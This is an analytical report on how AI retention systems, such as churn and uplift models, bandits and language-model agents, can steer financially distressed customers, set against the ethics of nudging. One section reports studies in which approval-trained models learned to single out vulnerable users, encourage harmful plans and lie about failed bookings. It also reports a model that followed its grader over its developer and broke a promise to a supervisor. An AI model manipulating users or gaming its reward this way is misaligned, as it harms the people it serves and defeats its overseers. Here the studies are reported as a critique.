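# The limits of legitimate choice architecture in AI systems that retain financially distressed customers

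## Retention, choice architecture and financial distress

Customer retention is a business's effort to keep its existing customers. Many firms that sell credit, insurance and mental-health support now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. A model estimates which customers are likely to leave, and the same software or an attached chatbot picks a message, a discount or a screen meant to change their minds. Some of these customers are short of money. Staying may be good for them if the product stops a debt from growing or pays for a flooded kitchen, but it may also cost them money they need for food. The question is how far firms may go in steering these customers, and when a regulator or court should stop them.

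The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law in the United States. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes EU laws and helps enforce them.

### The basic terms

*Choice architecture* is how options are arranged and presented, including their order, their wording, the number of steps each one needs, and which one takes effect if a person does nothing. A canteen has a choice architecture whether it puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf or the reverse. Since options have to be arranged somehow, a sensible objection has to be to a particular arrangement.

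A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that steers people predictably, removes no option and is easy to refuse. The usual example is a workplace pension that enrols new staff automatically and lets anyone opt out with a short form. Philosophers disagree about which nudges respect the people they steer, but the definition excludes anything that is hard to refuse, such as a pension scheme that makes staff write three letters to opt out.

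It would be closer to *sludge*, which is unjustified friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. An example is a gym that signs up members online in two minutes but accepts cancellations only by post. Some friction is justified, as when a bank holds a large transfer to a new payee for an hour to catch fraud.

A *dark pattern* is an interface design that tricks, pressures or obstructs people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as adding a paid warranty to a shopper's basket without asking. Dark patterns overlap with sludge. A cancel button buried four menus deep is both, but a fake countdown timer is a dark pattern that adds no friction, and a needlessly long paper form is sludge that involves no interface.

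*Churn* is the share of customers who leave in a given period. If a streaming service starts the month with 10,000 subscribers and 300 of them cancel, its monthly churn is 3%. A *retention system* is software that predicts which customers may leave and chooses messages, offers or screens to keep them. It may be a scoring model, a conversational agent or both. For example, a phone company's software might flag a customer whose contract is about to end and text her a cheaper plan.

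*Financial distress* means being unable, or nearly unable, to pay bills and debts when they are due. A household that pays its rent and then has to leave the electricity bill until the next payday is in financial distress, even if it has not yet received a final demand.

### What leaving means in each market

A customer who leaves a money app usually cancels a subscription, losing some budgeting tools and low-balance alerts but no longer paying the fee. Leaving a repayment plan, which lets a borrower clear a debt in instalments, is more serious because the borrower still owes the debt. The lender may go back to demanding the full sum, add charges or record a default. A message urging the customer to reconsider could therefore be a kindness to someone leaving a repayment plan, though it could be a nuisance to someone cancelling an app.

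Insurance customers can leave by letting a policy *lapse*, which means they stop paying and the cover ends, or by *switching* to another insurer. Customers who switch stay insured, often for less money, while those who lapse lose their cover. Someone who gives up a life policy in middle age may pay far more for a replacement, because insurers price on age and health. A retention system that counts both events as churn gives equal priority to preventing each, although preventing a lapse may protect the customer and preventing a switch may only keep the price up. Most UK adults could be affected, since 84% held general insurance, the class that includes car and home cover, in 2025, according to the FCA's *Helping consumers navigate their financial lives*.

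In mental-health support, leaving may mean ending sessions with a human therapist, often through a platform that bills by the week or month, or cancelling an app for meditation, mood tracking or conversation with a chatbot. People stop because they feel better, because the service is not helping, or because they can no longer pay, and the billing record looks much the same in each case. Breaking off therapy partway through can do real harm, while cancelling an unused app only stops the payments.

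### Why firms want customers to stay

Winning a customer costs money up front in advertising, introductory discounts, identity checks and, especially in insurance, broker commission. The firm earns that money back only if the customer stays for a while. Some providers also have better reasons to retain people. A debt adviser wants clients to finish their repayment plans, and a therapist does not want a patient to drop out after the second session.

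Small reductions in churn are valuable to a subscription business. If a constant share *c* of customers leaves each month, the average customer makes 1/*c* monthly payments before leaving. For a service that costs £6 a month, churn of 5% gives an average of 20 payments, or £120. If churn falls to 4%, the average rises to 25 payments, or £150. This reduction of one percentage point raises the revenue from each customer by a quarter.

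That calculation includes the same £6 for a customer who stays because the service is useful and for one who gave up looking for the cancel button. Giving up may be an irritation for a customer with money to spare, but it is much more serious for one who cannot cover the week's bills, so it matters how many customers are in that position.

### How many people are in financial distress

The FCA's measure of low financial resilience is the closest official British measure to financial distress. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), based on 17,950 interviews between February and June 2024, found that 24% of UK adults, or 13.1 million people, had low financial resilience. The share has hardly changed since 2017, when it was 23%.

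An adult is in this group if they meet any of three criteria. The first is low savings (14% of adults). For instance, their household could not get through a week without its main income, or would struggle if the rent or mortgage rose by less than £50 a month. The second is finding bills or credit commitments a heavy burden (13%). The third is what the FCA calls financial difficulty, which means missing bills or credit payments in at least three of the last six months (8%, or 4.5 million people).

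The routes overlap only partly. Only 34% of people with low financial resilience were in financial difficulty by the FCA's definition. The other two thirds had not missed payments in three of the past six months, though many had almost nothing to fall back on. A firm that looks for distress only in missed payments will therefore overlook most of the people whom an unexpected bill could push into difficulty. Income is not a reliable guide either, since low resilience affected 48% of adults in households with less than £15,000 a year but also 13% of those in households with £50,000 or more.

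Financial distress is narrower than *vulnerability*, a term regulators often use. The FCA defines vulnerable consumers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It groups those circumstances under health, life events, resilience and capability (such as confidence with money and digital skills). A recently widowed person with a large pension may be vulnerable without being short of money. In 2024, 49% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, so it is a poor trigger for special treatment unless a firm is prepared to offer that treatment to about half its customers.

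The Federal Reserve asks US households each year how they would meet an unexpected $400 expense. In the latest survey, 63% of adults said they would use cash or its equivalent, the same share as a year earlier (Federal Reserve, 2026). The other 37% includes people who could pay, such as those who would put the bill on a credit card and clear it over several months. In the same survey, 73% of adults said they were doing at least okay financially, down from a high of 78% in 2021.

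Other American measures give quite different figures. *Many Americans Are Struggling to Afford Basic Necessities* (Horowitz, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 44% of adults had trouble paying for a basic necessity in the past year. *Consumers' financial vulnerability hits record high* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Financial Health Network, a nonprofit, classed 17% of households as financially vulnerable, the highest share since at least 2018.

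These figures are compatible because they use different thresholds. The Pew figure counts people with at least one bad month in a year, while the FCA's "financial difficulty" requires three bad months in six. The figures are no basis for comparing the two countries, and none of them describes a particular firm's customers. But depending mostly on how it defines distress, a company that promises extra care for distressed customers could be promising it to one customer in twelve or to more than one in three.

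### Money trouble and poor mental health

People who are short of money are much more likely than others to have mental health problems, so the markets for credit and mental-health support share many customers. The charity whose figures British writers quote most often, the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute (2024), reports that 46% of people in problem debt also have a mental health problem, and that 18% of people with mental health problems are in problem debt, compared with 5% of other people. These figures come from a 2014 survey that covered only England.

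Liubertiene, Sloman and colleagues report on a later round of the same survey, from 2023/4, in *Common mental health conditions*. They counted people as having problem debt if they were seriously behind on at least one repayment or had lost their gas, electricity or another utility because of it. Of those adults, 39.0% had a common mental health condition, meaning some form of depression or anxiety disorder, compared with 18.4% of adults without problem debt. The 39.0% may not be comparable with the earlier 46%, because it adjusts for age and covers a specific set of conditions. People with problem debt are still about twice as likely as those without it to have one of these conditions.

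There is a similar gap in people's ability to keep up with everyday bills. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *Charity says ‘mental health awareness is not enough’* (2026) reports that, in a large UK household survey, 15% of people with mental health problems were behind on some or all of their household bills, compared with 5% of people without. In the previous twelve months, 26% of people with mental health problems had worried about affording enough food, compared with 9% of those without.

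Mental health problems and financial difficulties probably worsen each other, though surveys taken at a single moment cannot prove it. In polling for the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, 39% of people with a mental health problem said their finances had made it worse, and 32% of respondents said their mental health problems had worsened their finances. The FCA's survey suggests one way mental health problems might worsen finances. Among adults with a mental health condition, 25% had put off dealing with financial matters because of their health, for example by leaving letters unopened, and 18% had fallen into debt because they did not want to face a difficult financial situation. Some of these people also had physical illnesses, which their answers may reflect. Someone who cannot face opening a letter from their bank is unlikely to persevere with an awkward cancellation form.

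A firm can infer only a limited amount from this evidence about any one customer. If 18% of people with mental health problems are in problem debt, a therapy platform that assumed its users were in problem debt would be wrong about most of them. It would also be wrong to assume that they can all afford another month.

### An example: a money app at £6 a month

An invented example helps quantify the choices a firm faces. A money app costs £6 a month. It connects to customers' bank accounts, sorts their spending into categories and warns them when their balance is about to run out. In one month, 1,000 customers open the cancellation screen, 200 of whom are in financial distress. That proportion, one in five, is slightly below the share of UK adults with low financial resilience.

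If all 1,000 leave, the firm loses £6,000 of monthly revenue, including £1,200 from the 200 customers in distress. Over a year those 200 would have paid £14,400, or £72 each. That total is modest for the firm, but paying £72 may cause a household that would struggle with a £50 rise in its monthly rent to miss a bill.

Staying is not equally valuable to all 200, however. Suppose one of them is a woman who paid a £12 late-payment charge most months until the app's warnings helped her to stop. In a month when a warning saves her the charge, she is £6 better off for having the app, so she may end up poorer if she cancels in a hurry to cut her outgoings. Another is a man who has not opened the app since he changed jobs and gets nothing for his £6 a month. A screen that says "Are you sure? Our customers avoid hundreds of pounds in charges" might help her but cost him £72 a year. The firm's revenue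 figures would count keeping either customer as the same success, although the firm could largely tell the two apart from the bank transactions that the app already reads.

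## How a system trained on retention finds its tactics

A retention system can have up to four parts. A churn model estimates who is likely to leave, and an uplift model estimates whose decision a message or an offer would change. A bandit or a reinforcement learner chooses what to send and improves by trial and error. A language model may then hold the conversation. Many firms run only one or two of these parts. None of them needs an instruction to look for people who are short of money. Firms usually set the parts that make choices to maximise the number of customers who stay or the revenue those customers bring in.

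### Scoring the risk of leaving

A churn model is built from a table of past customers. Each row records what the firm knew about one customer on a given date, such as the price they paid and how often they had complained, and whether they left in the next six months. A fitting method, often logistic regression, finds the weights on those facts that best predict who left. The firm then applies the weights to its current customers to estimate each one's probability of leaving, which might be 3% for one and 40% for another.

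Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues built an early model to predict which customers would leave, based on the usage, billing, credit, application and complaint records of nearly 47,000 US mobile-phone subscribers. Some of these records can also indicate financial distress. A customer who has begun to pay late may be about to leave because she cannot afford the phone, and the model can rate her as likely to leave without anyone having asked about her finances.

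Firms have traditionally used churn scores to contact the customers at highest risk of leaving. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, argued that they should instead contact the customers most sensitive to the offer, whatever their risk. Her evidence came from two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America tested adding a gift to its renewal message, and a mobile operator in the Middle East tested a text offering extra credit to customers who topped up. Ascarza used the firms' records to model which kinds of customer had responded, then compared choosing whom to contact by risk with choosing by sensitivity to the offer.

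Choosing customers by their sensitivity to the intervention instead of their risk of leaving lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave raised churn. The figures are estimates of what each way of choosing customers would have achieved, because the comparison was a simulation run on the experimental data (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*).

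One explanation for why an offer could drive people out comes from *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away*, a 2007 white paper by Stochastic Solutions, which sells this kind of modelling. Customers with high scores are often already unhappy and stay only because they have not got round to leaving. A call from the company irritates some of them and reminds others that their contract is about to end.

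Even useful advice can make customers more likely to leave. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a firm encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of those who got no recommendation. The researchers found support for two explanations: the advice weakened customers' inertia, and it drew their attention to their past usage. A retention system can learn from results like these that it is more profitable to say nothing to some customers, which is a different problem from persuasion.

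Contacting high-risk customers sometimes works. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomised trial with a large telecoms company in which putting likely leavers on a call list cut their churn by 1.9 percentage points from a baseline of 17.2%. But a risk score gives no indication of whether contacting a customer will work.

### Estimating whose decision an action changes

An uplift model estimates the difference that the firm's action makes. For a customer with characteristics *x*, such as age, tariff and payment history, the uplift is

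*U*(*x*) = P(stay | action, *x*) − P(stay | no action, *x*)

where the vertical bar means "given". If a customer has a 95% chance of staying when left alone and a 97% chance after a phone call, the uplift of the call is two percentage points. If the call makes her more likely to leave, the uplift is negative.

Marketers have nicknames for the four kinds of customer that this formula separates. *Persuadables* are more likely to stay if the firm contacts them. *Sure things* stay and *lost causes* leave, whatever the firm does. *Sleeping dogs* leave because the firm contacts them.

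Stochastic Solutions describes one mobile operator whose retention campaign cut churn from 30% to 25%, and another whose campaign raised it from 9% to 10%. The second operator had contacted a million customers, so the campaign lost it about 10,000 of them. The campaign did work on some customers, and by contacting only the most promising 30%, the operator could have lowered its overall churn by about one percentage point.

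A firm can't observe the same customer both with and without an offer, so it has to compare groups. It withholds the offer from a random holdout group and compares those customers with similar ones who received it. The simplest method is to build a churn model for each group and subtract one prediction from the other. This often works badly because the characteristics that predict leaving tend to differ from those that predict a response to the offer.

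*Random Forests for Uplift Modeling* (Guelman, Guillén and Pérez-Marín, 2012) proposed a method for insurers that directly models how customers respond to an action. An uplift tree divides customers into two sets whose responses differ as much as possible, then divides each set again in the same way. A random forest combines many such trees, because chance patterns in the data can distort a single tree.

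*New trends in predictive modelling* (Guillén and Guelman, 2014) reports a test at a large Canadian car insurer. The insurer randomly divided about 12,000 customers due to renew into two groups. One group received a renewal letter and a courtesy call, and the other received no retention effort. The campaign had little effect when the insurer picked its targets at random, but a forest model identified 30% of customers for whom it was highly effective. Contacting anyone beyond that 30% reduced the benefit, because the campaign had negative effects among the rest. Two simpler models identified the 10% of customers most likely to leave but missed those whom the campaign influenced most.

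*Actionable predictive learning for insurance profit maximization* (Guelman and Guillén, 2014) includes an example tree that divides 30,000 clients into groups by how much a retention effort reduces their departures. The reduction is 6 percentage points in one group of 3,889 clients and 0.2 points in another of 5,417. The slides label the variables only X1, X2, X3 and X5, but real names would not change the calculation. The method would treat age and missed payments the same way, splitting on whichever best separates responsive customers from unresponsive ones.

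Uplift also doesn't measure why a customer stayed. An uplift of 25 points could come from a discount that made the product affordable, or from a page that confused people until they gave up trying to cancel. Ranking by profit can favour the confusing page. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* presents a method that ranks customers by the cash an intervention adds after its cost. A discount costs the firm part of the fee, so a worrying message that keeps the same customer at full price is more profitable.

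### Choosing the message

Guelman and Guillén illustrate the choice of action with an insurer that can send a promotion in a red or a blue envelope. Some clients renew whichever colour they get, some never renew, some renew only after a blue envelope, and some only after a red one. The best policy is to send each client the colour that works, and the insurer does not need to know why it works.

A *bandit* is an algorithm that finds such a policy while the business is running. Suppose a firm has two cancellation screens. The bandit first shows each to about half the customers. As results come in, it shows the screen that keeps more customers more often, but still tries the other occasionally in case the early results were luck. A contextual bandit does the same for each type of customer, so people with low balances may see a different screen from everyone else.

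A *reinforcement learner* handles sequences of actions with delayed rewards. It might learn to send a reminder in the first week and hold back the discount until the customer opens the cancellation page, with a reward only if she is still paying three months later.

Firms can buy software like this ready-made. ProsperStack's *Cancellation flows* advertises an "AI Autopilot" that keeps prioritising the offers that perform best. The company reports more than 8 million cancellation sessions and over $75 million in retained revenue. Chargebee, which sells billing software, lets firms test cancellation pages with randomised, rules-based or machine-learned targeting. In insurance, BCG's *Always-On Retention* describes a move from periodic campaigns to systems that adapt after every interaction.

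### Agents that negotiate, and how their makers are paid

A language model gives the system many more actions to choose from. A cancellation page might have a dozen versions, but an agent in conversation can say almost anything and adapt it to what the customer has just said. *Lasting relationships*, published by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, describes several agents that already do retention work. An insurer's agent detects when a customer is leaning towards cancelling and makes a personalised offer before the decision is final. A travel platform's agent explains the benefits of a membership plan and suggests alternatives, and Sierra credits it with a 5% increase in members keeping their plans. Sierra calls its agents "expert negotiators", and some compose their own offers instead of picking from a list.

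SiriusXM, an audio company with 34 million subscribers according to Sierra, is adding what Sierra calls memory and context to its agent so that it can build on earlier conversations. The agent might then have a record that a customer once mentioned losing her job. It could use that record to suggest a cheaper plan, or to choose the appeal most likely to work on someone worried about money.

Vendors often have a direct financial interest in retention. Under Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, a client pays when the agent achieves an agreed outcome, such as "a saved cancellation". Sierra also promises to keep refining the agent after launch. Churnkey, a rival retention vendor, "prices around the revenue you save". The much smaller TrustRetain advertises a fee of 20% of saved revenue if the customer is still active after 14 days.

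Sierra argues, with some justification, that paying by outcome aligns its incentives with those of its clients. But the person trying to cancel is not a party to the contract, and the vendor is paid for retaining them whether or not staying helps them. This incentive can shape the language model's behaviour without any retraining. If staff rewrite the agent's instructions every week and keep the version that retains the most customers, they are selecting for persuasion much as a bandit algorithm does.

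These marketing pages are good evidence of what firms can buy and how vendors charge for it, but they do not establish that customers were harmed. Sierra says its agents are honest and avoid hard sells, and a client could agree to pay for a quick cancellation as readily as for a save. The published success rates are also weak evidence of uplift. Churnkey gives an average save rate of 36.4% of cancellations for its AI company clients, but some of those customers would have changed their minds anyway.

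The definition of a save varies by software. In *Retention performance*, the payments company Stripe defines it as a customer who was trying to cancel, accepted an offer and is still subscribed seven days later. Stripe also reports the revenue saved and the share of people who accept an offer after seeing it, which it describes as showing how persuasive the offer is. None of these figures measure whether the customer was glad a month later to have stayed.

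Stripe's save rate excludes anyone who abandons the cancellation process without accepting an offer or cancelling. That is reasonable, because such a person has not decided anything, but it means a firm can raise its save rate by making cancellation confusing. Suppose 100 customers try to cancel, 20 accept an offer and 80 cancel, for a save rate of 20%. If the firm adds confusing screens and 30 of the 80 give up on cancelling for good, the rate becomes 20 out of 70, or about 29%, although no one else has accepted an offer.

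### Why staying is a poor measure of value

A firm might reply that people who keep a product must value it. This argument relies on *revealed preference*, the assumption in economics that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when an online platform relies on this assumption. The platform in the paper is designed only to make its users happy, but it can observe how long they stay and not how much they benefit.

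In the model, a person scrolling through posts or videos has two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Kleinberg and his co-authors treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. Each item is worth *v* on average to system 2 until system 2 has had enough, and looking at an item uses time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. The item also has a probability *p* of hooking system 1, which sends the person on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the content's "moreishness", a quality potato chips also have.

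The visit therefore has a part the person wants, followed by an overrun. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*. Adding the two parts gives the expected length of the visit, E[*T*], and its expected value to the person, E[*S*]:

E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

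If the second expression would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the person does not visit at all, so both quantities are zero.

Take *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items viewed | Expected net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
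| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |

As moreishness increases, engagement rises by half and the value of a visit falls to zero. The person abruptly quits if moreishness goes just beyond the level in the last row. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero value.

Visits can also get longer because the platform has improved its content, in which case *v* and *q* rise, and engagement and value rise together. Often the two effects mix, since a more enjoyable video may also be harder to switch off. Visits get longer whether the platform has improved its content or only made it harder to leave, so the platform needs information other than visit length to tell which has happened.

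The model is about media, so it fits subscriptions imperfectly. The man who never opens his money app is not hooked on it, but his firm has the same measurement problem, because it sees the monthly payment and not what the subscription is worth to him. The model may even understate the harm in his case, because it is built on the assumption that people foresee a bad bargain and stay away, so a user's value never falls below zero. Someone who subscribes and then gives up halfway through a cancellation can go on losing money every month.

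### Language models trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when developers train a language model on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards replies the users liked and away from ones they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

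One setting resembled therapy. Users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some would approve of a reply that encouraged it. When all users would approve, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2% of users open to such influence, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background information and to encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The background texts typically implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result still held when the researchers left that information out.

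The usual safeguards gave limited protection. Mixing in safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in another, where the model was supposed to book tickets with a tool that kept failing. The filter stopped the model from learning to lie that the booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the version that targeted 2% of users, presumably because they did not include the cues that set off the behaviour.

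The experiment had no real users. Its models were tiny by 2026 standards, although the researchers found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters. It still clearly shows how the targeting can arise. A retention agent is rewarded when a customer stays rather than when a user gives a thumbs up, but both rewards come from a person the model can influence.

Later work looked at whether training also teaches models to do whatever is rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty.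 The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late snapshot's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader, and it followed the grader's criteria over its own developer's wishes.

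A retention firm could create a similar conflict by telling its agent never to pressure customers while training it on how many stay. Højmark and colleagues tested coding, not sales conversations, and used research snapshots that OpenAI had not made safe for release, so their percentages cannot be applied to a retention agent. But their result is a good reason not to assume that an agent will follow a written instruction when its training rewards something else.

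### The money app's three-screen exit

A retention system can end up concentrating on people in distress even without a language model. In the money-app example, 1,000 customers open the cancellation screen in a month, and 200 of them are in financial distress. Suppose the firm uses a bandit algorithm to choose between two cancellation processes.

The plain exit is a single button, and 10% of the 200 customers in distress and 10% of the 800 others change their minds and stay. The other exit has three screens: a list of features, a question about the customer's reasons, and an appeal saying that customers avoid hundreds of pounds in charges. It keeps 35% of the customers in distress and 15% of the others. Each extra person who stays pays £6 a month for three months, or £18 in total. Suppose three months of the service are worth £20 to each of the others but only £6, on average, to each customer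 in distress.

| | Other customers (800) | Customers in distress (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay after the plain exit | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Stay after the three-screen exit | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Extra customers who stay | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Extra fees they pay | £720 | £900 | £1,620 |
| Value of the service to them | £800 | £300 | £1,100 |
| Their net gain or loss | +£80 | −£600 | −£520 |

The firm gains £1,620 and its customers lose £520. People in distress are a fifth of those who open the screen but more than half of the extra customers who stay. They bear the whole loss, an average of £12 each, though some of them gain, such as the woman whose alerts save her from late-payment charges.

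These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the service were worth more than £16.40 to the average distressed customer who stayed, the customers as a group would come out ahead. The stronger response of distressed people to the three screens is also an assumption. It is plausible, since many people with money worries find financial tasks hard to face, but in a real app the firm would have to measure it.

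Nobody at the firm has to intend this outcome. A designer may have written the three screens to remind people of features they had forgotten. The bandit records that 19% of customers stay after one exit and 10% after the other, so it sends more people to the first. A manager sees that saves have nearly doubled. The customers are £520 worse off whether or not a system without intentions can manipulate anyone, a question on which philosophers disagree.

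The firm does not need a record of who is in distress, either. If the bandit uses no customer data and shows everyone the three screens, 50 of the 90 extra stayers are in distress. Using ordinary customer data can concentrate the effect on people in distress. Suppose the app records whether a customer's balance is below £50, which is true of 70% of those in distress and 10% of the others. That makes 220 customers with low balances, 140 of them in distress. If the screens' effect depends on whether a customer is in distress but not on their balance, the uplift is about 18 percentage points among customers with low balances and 6.5 points among the rest.

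An uplift model would therefore rank customers with low balances first. If the firm then showed the three screens only to them, 64% of the people who saw the screens would be in distress, compared with 20% of everyone trying to cancel. Deleting the balance from the data might not change much, because the app's bank records also contain overdraft fees, bounced payments and the date wages arrive.

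## When steering someone to stay is legitimate

A firm accused of steering its customers can answer that it is only nudging them. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, developed the idea of the nudge, and they apply it to companies as well as governments. They call their position *libertarian paternalism*: libertarian because people remain free to refuse, and paternalist because the aim is to make them better off. Applied to a cancellation screen, the defence rests on four claims:

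1. The firm has to design the exit somehow, and any design will affect how many people leave.
2. The firm may choose a design that makes customers better off by their own judgement.
3. This particular screen or message does so.
4. Anyone who still wants to leave can easily refuse it.

If all four are true, a customer has little to complain about. But a firm that is right about its typical customer can still be wrong about those who are short of money.

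### Someone has to design the exit

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to leave customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would have chosen anyway. Hardly anyone would defend the second or third option. The fourth may be impossible if what customers choose depends on the order. That leaves her with arranging the food for the customers' welfare. Sunstein makes the same point about the internet in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*: "No website lacks a design."

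Defaults can have large effects. In one study that Sunstein and Thaler cite, initial enrolment in a workplace pension rose from 49% to 86% when staff had to opt out instead of opting in. They also compare car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey's standard policy was cheaper and gave no right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid extra for that right. Pennsylvania's standard policy included the right, and 75% of drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted different things.

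This argument is not enough to justify a retention team's steering. The director's four strategies omit the most natural one for a business, which is to put the most profitable option first. A firm must offer some way to cancel, but the process doesn't need three screens, and the firm doesn't have to contact customers who haven't been in touch.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that shaping people's choices is permissible when it is unavoidable. But in a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they add that calculated shaping still "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly. For example, a customer who misses the cancel link because the page is untidy is unlucky, but a team that tested six positions and kept the least noticeable has imposed its will on the customers who miss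 it.

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that people who intervene deliberately take on responsibilities, even if some influence was inevitable. They have policy-makers in mind, but retention teams are at least as deliberate. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition and consumer law, describes in its *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022) how online firms test different versions of a page on real customers to find the most effective one.

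### The firm gains when the customer stays

Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to restrain private firms, since a cafeteria that serves healthy but terrible food will lose its customers. The CMA partly agrees, saying that where customers are active, firms have good reason to make their websites pleasant to use and protect their reputations. But competition restrains a firm mainly because its customers can leave, so it offers the least protection against a system that stops them from leaving.

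In a 2015 newspaper column, Thaler proposed three principles for nudging. The nudge should be transparent and never misleading. Opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with one mouse click. There should be good reason to believe that the behaviour it encourages will improve the welfare of the people nudged. He also urged customers to turn down questionable offers, so that firms would have less reason to make them.

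The Systemic Justice Project's *Why rely on the nudged to nudge the nudgers* (2015) replied that the theory of nudging starts from the finding that people are bad at following such advice, which is a reason to regulate firms instead. This seems right, particularly for customers who have little time to compare providers. Sunstein has since made a similar concession in *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018), where he says that private actors sometimes profit from exploiting people's biases and includes mortgages and credit cards among his examples.

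Steering someone is not wrong just because it is profitable. A dentist earns money when a reminder brings in a patient, and the patient may be glad of the reminder. But profit is a reason to ask for evidence that the person being steered benefits. An employer that matches its staff's pension contributions pays more when they enrol, so it has little to gain from exaggerating the benefits. A subscription firm, by contrast, earns its fee whether or not staying is good for the customer.

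It also matters whether the customer asked for this kind of help. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, finds little to object to when someone chooses a partner who will nudge them, or goes to work for an openly paternalistic company. A customer of the money app has arguably chosen to let it nudge her about her spending, but she has not asked for its help in deciding whether to keep paying for it.

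### Before and after payday

Sunstein says that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Under this standard, a firm can't substitute its own idea of a good life for the customer's, but the customer's judgement may depend on when she is asked. Suppose a customer has an app that warns her about late-payment charges. She cancels it on the 27th, when she has £11 left, but she would have kept it if the firm had asked her on the 1st, just after payday.

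The firm might argue that being short of money distorted her judgement and that she saw things clearly on payday. But £6 matters more to her on the 27th, and on payday she may have forgotten how the month usually ends. Sunstein acknowledges that some people likewise fail to save for a pension because they need the money now, not because they are biased. Sunstein (2024) calls time-inconsistency, where people's preferences depend on when they choose, a "vexing problem" for the ethics of nudging.

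A customer's judgement that she values the app may also be a product of the screen she is shown. Sunstein and Thaler argue that people often have no settled preference until they see how the options are arranged. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that this makes people's own judgement an unstable standard, because they form their preferences as they choose. If a screen about avoiding hundreds of pounds in charges persuades the customer that she values the app, her saying so a minute later proves very little.

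Bovens asks whether a nudged choice fits the person's other preferences, and whether they would keep making it without the nudge. The woman wants to avoid charges all month, so keeping the app fits her preferences. The man who hasn't opened it since he changed jobs has no such aim.

A firm could also borrow a method from a study by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi. As Sunstein and Thaler describe it, employees saw the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, the average of their colleagues' choices and the median. Only 20% preferred their own to the median. The money app could show a sample of customers two unlabelled budgets for the coming year. One would include the app's fees and the charges they would probably pay with its help, and the other would include only the charges they would probably pay without it. The firm could ask them which they preferred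 before payday and again after it. Many might give the same answer both times. Where the answers differed, the firm would have no good reason to prefer the one that kept the customer paying.

A firm could also let customers decide in advance how much help they want. Sunstein distinguishes making a choice from choosing whether to make one, and thinks we should generally respect a wish not to choose. A customer could ask for a warning before her home insurance ends, or ask never to see a retention message. The firm would learn more about what she wants from either instruction than from a click on a crowded screen.

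### A step that is easy for most people

*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes a definition from Thaler and Sunstein's book in which a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Hausman and Welch's version counts time, trouble and social sanctions among the costs, which vary from person to person.

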